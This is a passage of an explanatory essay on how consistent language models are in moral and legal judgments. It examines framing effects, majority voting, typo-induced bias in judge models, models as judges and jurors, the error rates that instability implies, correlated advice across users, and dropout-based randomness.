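Huang therefore compared the yes-or-no answers with each model's stance on each dilemma, θ, which comes from separate ratings of how acceptable the two courses are. The curve fitted to the answers is:

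p₊ = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here m is the model's susceptibility, which is how much the wording shifts its stance. The parameter s describes how gradually answers change from "no" to "yes" as the stance changes, so a small s means a decisive model. The next table gives b for two invented models with s = 0.1.

| | Undecided dilemma (θ = 0) | Decided dilemma (θ = 0.8) |
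|---|---|---|
| Susceptible model (m = 0.2) | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Robust model (m = 0.02) | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A test made up of decided dilemmas would give both models a perfect score.

Three real models with small effects on the ordinary test differed in this way. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet the word "yes" or "no" hardly affected its answers. Its m for the word effect was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is fairly good evidence that it was robust to the word, though it had a verdict effect of +0.22. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas. The fitted curves suggest that it favored both "no" and whichever option came first, and that these biases largely offset each other. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was only 0.03, so its answers switched too abruptly to show how susceptible it was.

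To check the method, Huang used Haiku's fitted curves to predict its results on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes-or-no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. For position, the predicted effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. These predictions are close, but assuming that the old averages would hold would have predicted the position effect better and the word effect worse. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The curves help explain why an average is near zero, but they have not yet predicted new results much better than the average itself.

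Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna gave opposite verdicts on the Rwanda dilemma, and every other model agreed with Luna. About 40% of people in the original study chose to break the rule, as Gemini did. Huang found that Gemini had not misread the rating scale. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low did, and its explanations supported the same choice, so the models disagreed about the case itself.

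### What averaging removes

A common way to get a steadier answer is to run a model several times and combine the results. If a single run has variance noise², the average of n independent runs has variance noise²/n. The bias stays the same, because every run has the same expected error:

mean squared error of the average = bias² + noise²/n

Suppose a model calls an act "wrong" in 60% of runs. Taking the majority verdict has the following effect:

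| Runs | Variance of the average verdict | Majority mistaken if the act is acceptable | Majority mistaken if the act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 0.022 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 0.002 | 98% | 2% |

A majority vote over repeated runs selects the verdict that the model already favours. Over many cases, this improves accuracy if the model favours the right verdict more often than not, but only up to a limit. Suppose the model gives the right verdict in 80% of runs on each of 70 cases, and in 30% of runs on each of another 30. Single runs get 65 of the 100 cases right on average. A majority vote over very many runs gets the 70 right and the other 30 wrong. A user who sees only the majority verdicts also can't see the disagreement between runs that might have warned them of these errors.

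Averaging over reversed questions can also cancel the pull toward "no". In the example with p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.9, the average rate of endorsement is 0.6, which is the stance z on a scale from 0 to 1. The pull cancels completely only if it has equal and opposite effects on the two questions, and any lean in the stance itself remains. In Huang's rating questions, noise between runs made up only 9.8% of the variance across question forms for the median configuration. The rest came from the forms, so repeating one form many times would leave most of the variation in place.

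Researchers can also avoid set answers altogether. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and when both found one, they always agreed on which course the reply had chosen. The decisions also correlated well with the models' ratings (median 0.87). Sorting free replies worked much less well in the Reddit experiment by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, probably because it had five categories of blame instead of two courses of action. Free replies avoid bias towards a particular word or label, but a model that favours the wrong course will still recommend it.

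Another idea is to request several estimates in one reply. Psychologists have found that averaging two or more guesses by the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether a similar method works for models, using tasks about probabilities and everyday choices rather than moral dilemmas. In one task, a model estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher was a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked directly, and figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%, when asked for five estimates with weights.

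The main experiment tested current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, against predictions published in advance. Of 45 tests, 11 showed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had decided would matter, and it was an increase in error. GPT-OSS 120B gave lower probabilities to events that the prompt had just described as having happened.

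A follow-up experiment compared asking for several estimates with asking for estimates and weights. Requesting the weights increased three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest increase was in the gap between answers to differently framed versions of the same question, the kind of inconsistency that a flip pair measures. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from requesting the weights, not the weighting itself. The model writes all five estimates in one reply, so each can depend on those before it, and the formula for independent runs doesn't apply.

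### Random typos, one-sided errors

Averaging also fails when random faults in a text shift the verdict in one direction. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* found this effect in models that check text for social prejudice. In its title, "noise" means typos and informal spelling, and "bias" means prejudice.

The researchers started with answers to loaded questions. For example, two employees were working a double shift, one was exhausted by noon, and the question was which of them lacked stamina. A neutral answer would say there was not enough information. Four models then judged whether each of 3,822 answers picked out one of the two people or neither, first in clean text and then with surface errors added.

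The errors made the judges far more likely to change a label from neutral to one that named a person than to do the reverse. At realistic error rates, the imbalance reached 120 to 1. Random relabelling would also produce some imbalance, because two of the three labels name a person. If about half the answers started as neutral, changes away from neutral would be about twice as common as changes toward it. That can't explain a ratio of 120 to 1, but it makes small imbalances hard to interpret. The imbalance was statistically significant for three of the four judges and was closer to even in the more robust ones.

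This error would count as bias caused by wording in a moral verdict, even though the typos were random. The locally run judges used greedy decoding, so averaging repeated answers about the same misspelled text would not remove the error.

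## Does lower variance make a model more reliable than a person?

Most of the models compared so far repeat their moral verdicts more often than people do. The error equation implies that a judge with less noise makes smaller errors on average if bias stays the same. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) applies this idea to criminal sentencing. Nobody knows the correct sentences, so the study used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did.

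A model can beat this standard without being closer to every plausible right answer, though the study argues otherwise. Suppose four judges give an offender 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, and a model always gives 6. The judges' average is 5, so the model is 1 year away from it, while the judges are 2 years away on average. The table shows the mean squared error for three possible right sentences.

| Right sentence | Judges' error | Model's error |
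|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 1 |
| 8 years | 14 | 4 |
| 2 years | 14 | 16 |

If the right sentence is 2 years, the judges are too harsh on average and the model is even harsher, and this extra bias outweighs its lack of noise. A model that always gave 5 years would be more accurate than the judges whatever the right sentence was, because it would have their bias without their noise.

Consistency also has value apart from accuracy. Fischman gives two reasons in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. People can plan their lives if they can predict how a court will rule, and it seems unjust for one offender to get a longer sentence than an equally guilty one because a harsher judge heard the case. Legal scholars disagree about whether that difference is itself an injustice or only shows that at least one of the sentences was wrong.

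Moral judgments that change from day to day also raise a logical problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that people expect a reason when someone calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday. A diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next needs no such reason. Incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and if we can't tell which is mistaken, we have grounds to distrust both.

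### What instability proves

This argument gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a judge gives a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" on each of a set of cases, then judges them all again, and each case has one right answer. Where the two verdicts differ, exactly one is mistaken. Where they match, either both are right or both are mistaken. If the verdicts differ in a share d of the cases and are both mistaken in a share m, there are d + 2m mistakes per case, spread over two verdicts:

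average error rate = d/2 + m

Since m can't be negative, the average error rate is at least d/2.

Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, applies the same reasoning to 290 American criminal trials in which the judge recorded the verdict they would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of the trials, so the less accurate of the two was wrong in at least 11.5%. With further statistical assumptions, Spencer estimated error rates of 17% for the juries and 12% for the judges. These average 14.5%, which implies that both were wrong in about 3% of trials. The trials were not a random sample, and Spencer warns against applying the figures to other cases.

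People reversed 14% of their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas after a week, so at least 7% of those verdicts were mistaken. The next table applies the formula to some of the models as well.

| Judge | Difference between the two answers | Answers that differed | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One week | 14% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 14% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 1% | 0.6% |
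| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Approve" changed to "oppose" | At least 91% | 45% |

The last two rows describe the same model with its reasoning off. It almost always repeated its answer to an identical question, but its strong tendency to answer "no" led to opposite verdicts when the question was reversed. Low variation under one kind of repetition therefore doesn't rule out high variation under another.

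The minimum assumes that each dilemma has only one right answer. Fischman shows that the minimum error rate falls if the law leaves some cases open. In our formula, if both answers are acceptable in a share u of cases, up to u of the disagreement may involve no mistake, and the minimum drops to (d − u)/2. If one sacrificial dilemma in seven were open in this way, and all the reversals happened on those dilemmas, the 14% would not prove any error.

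At the other extreme, a judge with d = 0 could have any error rate from 0 to 100%, because m could be anything. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges make the same wrong decision in every case. When a third judge who is always right joins them, disagreement between pairs of judges rises from zero to 67%, while the error rate falls from 100% to 67%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) similarly points out that when nobody can check a model's answers, one contradiction proves that the model is sometimes wrong, but no number of consistent answers can prove that it is always right.

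The formula also matches the error equation. If a judge is mistaken about a case with a fixed probability e, two independent verdicts differ with probability d = 2e(1 − e) and are both mistaken with probability m = e². So d/2 is the squared noise and m is the squared bias. Asking the same question again measures the noise but leaves the bias unknown.

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) reviews experiments that changed the order or wording of moral questions put to people. In one experiment, participants were asked whether lying to a friend while selling a car was worse than lying to a stranger. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% said it was, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the verdict for 22% of people. Across the experiments that found an effect, an average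 of 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under a different order or wording. Demaree-Cotton suggests that this may be reliable enough to give a moral intuition some initial justification.

But group percentages show only the net change, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. In Fischman's example from the US Supreme Court, Justice Thomas cast liberal votes in 29% of cases and Justice Ginsburg in 62%, so they had to disagree in at least 33% of cases, but they disagreed in 41%. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

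### The judge who never changes

A judge who calls every act wrong is perfectly consistent and easy to predict, but is mistaken about every acceptable act. Consistency alone therefore isn't enough, though it may still have value. A good test also has to check that the verdict changes when a relevant fact changes. *AI and the Law*, a summary of research on legal decisions by language models, proposes judging such systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

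Models can have a milder form of the same fault. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. Their verdicts varied less than people's, but *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that the models found the defendant guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. If both groups judged the same cases, they must have disagreed in at least 28% of comparisons, so the average of their two error rates was at least 14%. The figures don't show how much of that error came from each group. The models were also biased against White defendants, as people were.

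The models' bias against convicting may be desirable, since convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. But this reason to prefer the bias would apply just as well if their verdicts were noisy.

### One adviser for everyone

When many people consult the same model, the errors in the advice they get are not independent. Suppose 1,000 employees have each noticed the same safety fault and wonder whether to report it, and that they should. If each employee asks a different human adviser, and each adviser independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, about 200 will get bad advice and 800 will report the fault. If they all ask one model that is wrong on 10% of dilemmas and always gives the same answer to the same question, there is a 90% chance that everyone gets good advice and a 10% chance that nobody does.

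The model gives bad advice to 100 people on average, half as many as the human advisers, so it would be the better choice if every piece of bad advice did the same harm. But in this case one report may be enough to get the fault repaired. Somebody will almost certainly report it with separate human advisers, while there is a 10% chance that it stays hidden with the model.

Independent mistakes also partly cancel when people pool their advice. The table shows how often the majority is wrong, again with a 20% error rate for each person and a 10% error rate for the model.

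| Opinions consulted | People | The same model each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10% |

A group of five people, each twice as likely as the model to be mistaken, therefore does better than the model. This is the wisdom-of-crowds effect, which *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* contrasts with group discussions, where the first or last speaker can have an outsized influence.

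The example is too generous to people, because human advisers share mistakes too. If a whole culture is mistaken about 5% of dilemmas, any panel drawn from that culture will be wrong about at least 5% of them. A model's mistake may also be easier to correct, since one update reaches every user, while 1,000 advisers would each have to change their minds. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when everyone gets the same advice.

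Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found little overlap on science and trivia questions. When Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found much more overlap between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, about 3.5 times the number expected if their errors were unrelated. The finance study used newer models, and most of its questions were multiple choice, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from. Neither study used moral questions.

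Pooling judgments helps when the judges' errors have different causes. Making one model more random wouldn't help, because pooling its answers only strengthens the verdict it already gives most often.

### Variation that people may want to keep

People's verdicts also differ because their values do. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss a version of the objection that removing all variation might leave no room for moral values to change. A judge who sentences unusually leniently today may be applying a view that most people will hold in twenty years. One reply is that an institution can reduce noise and still revise its rules as values change. It can debate the change openly and then apply the new rule to everyone, instead of letting each sentence depend on which judge hears the case.

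This reply works better for a court than for a chatbot, whose users have little say in its rules. But the objection concerns lasting differences between people, and a model's variation between runs is a poor substitute for those. If a model calls an act acceptable in one run out of ten, that run doesn't reflect a lasting minority opinion, so reducing this noise doesn't silence anyone. Replacing many human judges with one model would remove dissent, even if the model were as noisy as a person.

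The usual way of testing models can hide the loss. As Guerdan and colleagues describe it, researchers collect several people's ratings of each item, combine them into a single "gold" label, and score the model by how often it matches that label. If 60% of people choose one reasonable answer and 40% choose another, a model that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score.

Katz and Zamir say that greater consistency is "generally a virtue in decision-making" but also discuss its shortcomings. One shortcoming their results suggest is that the models didn't weigh law against justice as people do. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the people involved, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. *AI and the Law* describes a similar contrast in contract disputes. People sometimes gave up a right or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship,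 while GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

Some human variation therefore comes from weighing considerations that the models leave out. If hardship matters, a judge who ignores it is biased in every case that involves it. Ideally, a judge would give hardship its proper weight every time, which would add no noise. But a comparison that measured only variance would favour a judge who ignored hardship over one who weighed it inconsistently.

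### Variation as a warning

When a model contradicts itself, the question may be hard. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of finance questions with known answers. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the agreement between answers from 0 to 1. The table counts results for each combination of question and type of alteration, treating scores of at least 0.8 as consistent.

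| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 6% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 34% |

Inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as consistent ones. But the models were consistent about 90% of the time, so 60% of all the wrong answers were consistent. For 78% of these, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every altered version. Discarding the inconsistent answers would cut the error rate by only about a third.

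Variation in a chatbot's answers can indicate that a moral case is close, but each user normally sees only one answer. If a model calls an act "wrong" in 60% of runs and "acceptable" in the rest, about six in ten users get the first answer and four get the second, with no sign that the case was close. Reporting a slight lean toward "wrong" to every user would give them more information with less noise.

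Reporting the strength of a verdict would also reveal changes that leave the verdict the same. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing rarely changes which moral intuition a person has, it may change how strongly they hold it. Similarly, an irrelevant remark could lower a model's confidence from 95% to 55% without changing its verdict.

Stated uncertainty is useful only if it tracks real difficulty, and Tan and colleagues' results offer partial evidence that it does. They sampled 15 answers to each factual question from four small models and separated errors a model repeated every time from errors that varied. They then compared two ways of spotting errors by how often each rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

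| Method | Errors that varied | Errors always repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the spread of the sampled answers | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |

Comparing several of a model's answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Asking the model how confident it is sometimes can, although this works less well for errors that vary between answers. A service could use both methods, sampling several answers in the background and then giving the user one verdict with a statement of confidence.

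Moral questions may be harder. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of 32 open models in dilemmas about self-driving cars. People strongly preferred to save the larger group but were divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions. Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of dilemma, so a model's confident answer is weak evidence that people would find the case easy.

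### Adding randomness on purpose

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether models would agree better with people if the models were less certain. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections that let words in the text influence one another. Developers normally use dropout during training, but the researchers applied it while the models answered, switching off 5% or 10% of the connections.

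The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers compared how much each of nine features, such as age or the number of lives, affected people's choices and each model's. They combined the nine differences into a single distance, which is zero when a model's average preferences match people's exactly. With 10% dropout, the distance shrank for 24 models, grew for seven and stayed the same for one. The average distance fell from about 1.30 to 1.16.

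The researchers attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their entropy figures leave room for another explanation. For a choice between two options, entropy runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (an even split). Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty within each scenario. Total entropy is the uncertainty of the model's average choice across all scenarios. The difference between them is called mutual information, and it measures how much the choice depends on the scenario. This invented example has two scenarios:

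| | Probability of "Case 1" in A | Probability of "Case 1" in B | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| After | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The model's confidence in each choice is the same in both rows, but it no longer gives "Case 1" the higher probability in both scenarios. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern with dropout. Total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about individual dilemmas, stayed almost the same. Dropout may have weakened a bias towards one label, or it may have pushed the probabilities up in some scenarios and down in others by chance, which would raise mutual information without making the models more sensitive to the facts. Running each scenario many times under dropout would help to distinguish these explanations.

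The model's agreement is with the average judgment of a crowd. As with the Reddit commenters, a model can match a divided crowd by giving contradictory answers on different runs, even if each person in the crowd would always give the same answer. A closer match shows better judgment only if the crowd's average is the right standard.

Kwon and colleagues raise some of these doubts. Dropout reduced agreement on some features, including age and species. They acknowledge that more variable choices could be undesirable when the stakes are high, and ask whether models should copy human judgment at all. They would prefer models to learn uncertainty about moral questions from their training data instead of having it added afterwards.

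In *Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026), Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues defend randomness more broadly, in response to Thinking Machines Lab's work on making a model return identical output for identical input. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that forcing it to give only one hides important information. They say a single fixed answer can conceal failures that appear under paraphrase and make abilities that emerge in larger models harder to detect. It also stops methods that compare several lines of reasoning from working properly. On safety, they argue that rare dangerous outputs may appear only after many runs, and that an attack that works once on a deterministic model will work every time.

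These are good reasons to sample many answers when testing a model. If a harmful reply has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing, a single run will almost certainly miss it, while 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. They are weaker reasons to give users random verdicts, because a service can compare many lines of reasoning and still return one conclusion.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of consistency: identical text, a stable distribution of answers, and "semantic stability", in which the meaning stays the same even if the words change. They recommend aiming for the last two, so they don't defend arbitrary verdicts either. A university judging misconduct cases mainly needs semantic stability, since two students can accept differently worded explanations more easily than opposite verdicts. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, published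 in ICLR Blogposts, similarly calls variability a "feature" of these models but urges researchers to adopt practices that make their results consistent.

### When lower variance is good evidence

In the formula for the average error rate, reversals add 7 percentage points for people but only 1 point for a model that changes 2% of its verdicts. On the same dilemmas, the model is therefore more accurate than people unless the share of cases it gets wrong both times exceeds theirs by 6 points or more.

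It is easiest to test whether a lower-variance model is more reliable than a person when an institution has adopted a standard. A university, for example, could have the model and its staff judge the same sample of files, then check both sets of verdicts against its misconduct code. Without a standard, researchers can at least reverse the questions, change irrelevant details, and check that the verdict responds to facts that nearly everyone considers relevant. Passing these tests rules out some ways a model could be consistently wrong, which makes its low variance stronger evidence that it is reliable.

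It also matters whether a model is less consistent when it is wrong. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) proposes that a model should be consistent in its correct answers and inconsistent in its wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 93% of the right answers were consistent, but so were 60% of the wrong ones. The odds that a consistent answer was right were therefore only about 1.5 times the odds for all answers, while the odds that an inconsistent answer was wrong were more than 5 times the odds for all answers.

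If training made a model equally consistent in its right and wrong answers, consistency would no longer be evidence of accuracy. This could be true of moral verdicts, since newer models are more decisive on dilemmas, perhaps because people prefer firm answers. On a contested dilemma with no agreed standard, researchers can't sort verdicts into right and wrong, so they can't measure how well a model's consistency predicts its accuracy.
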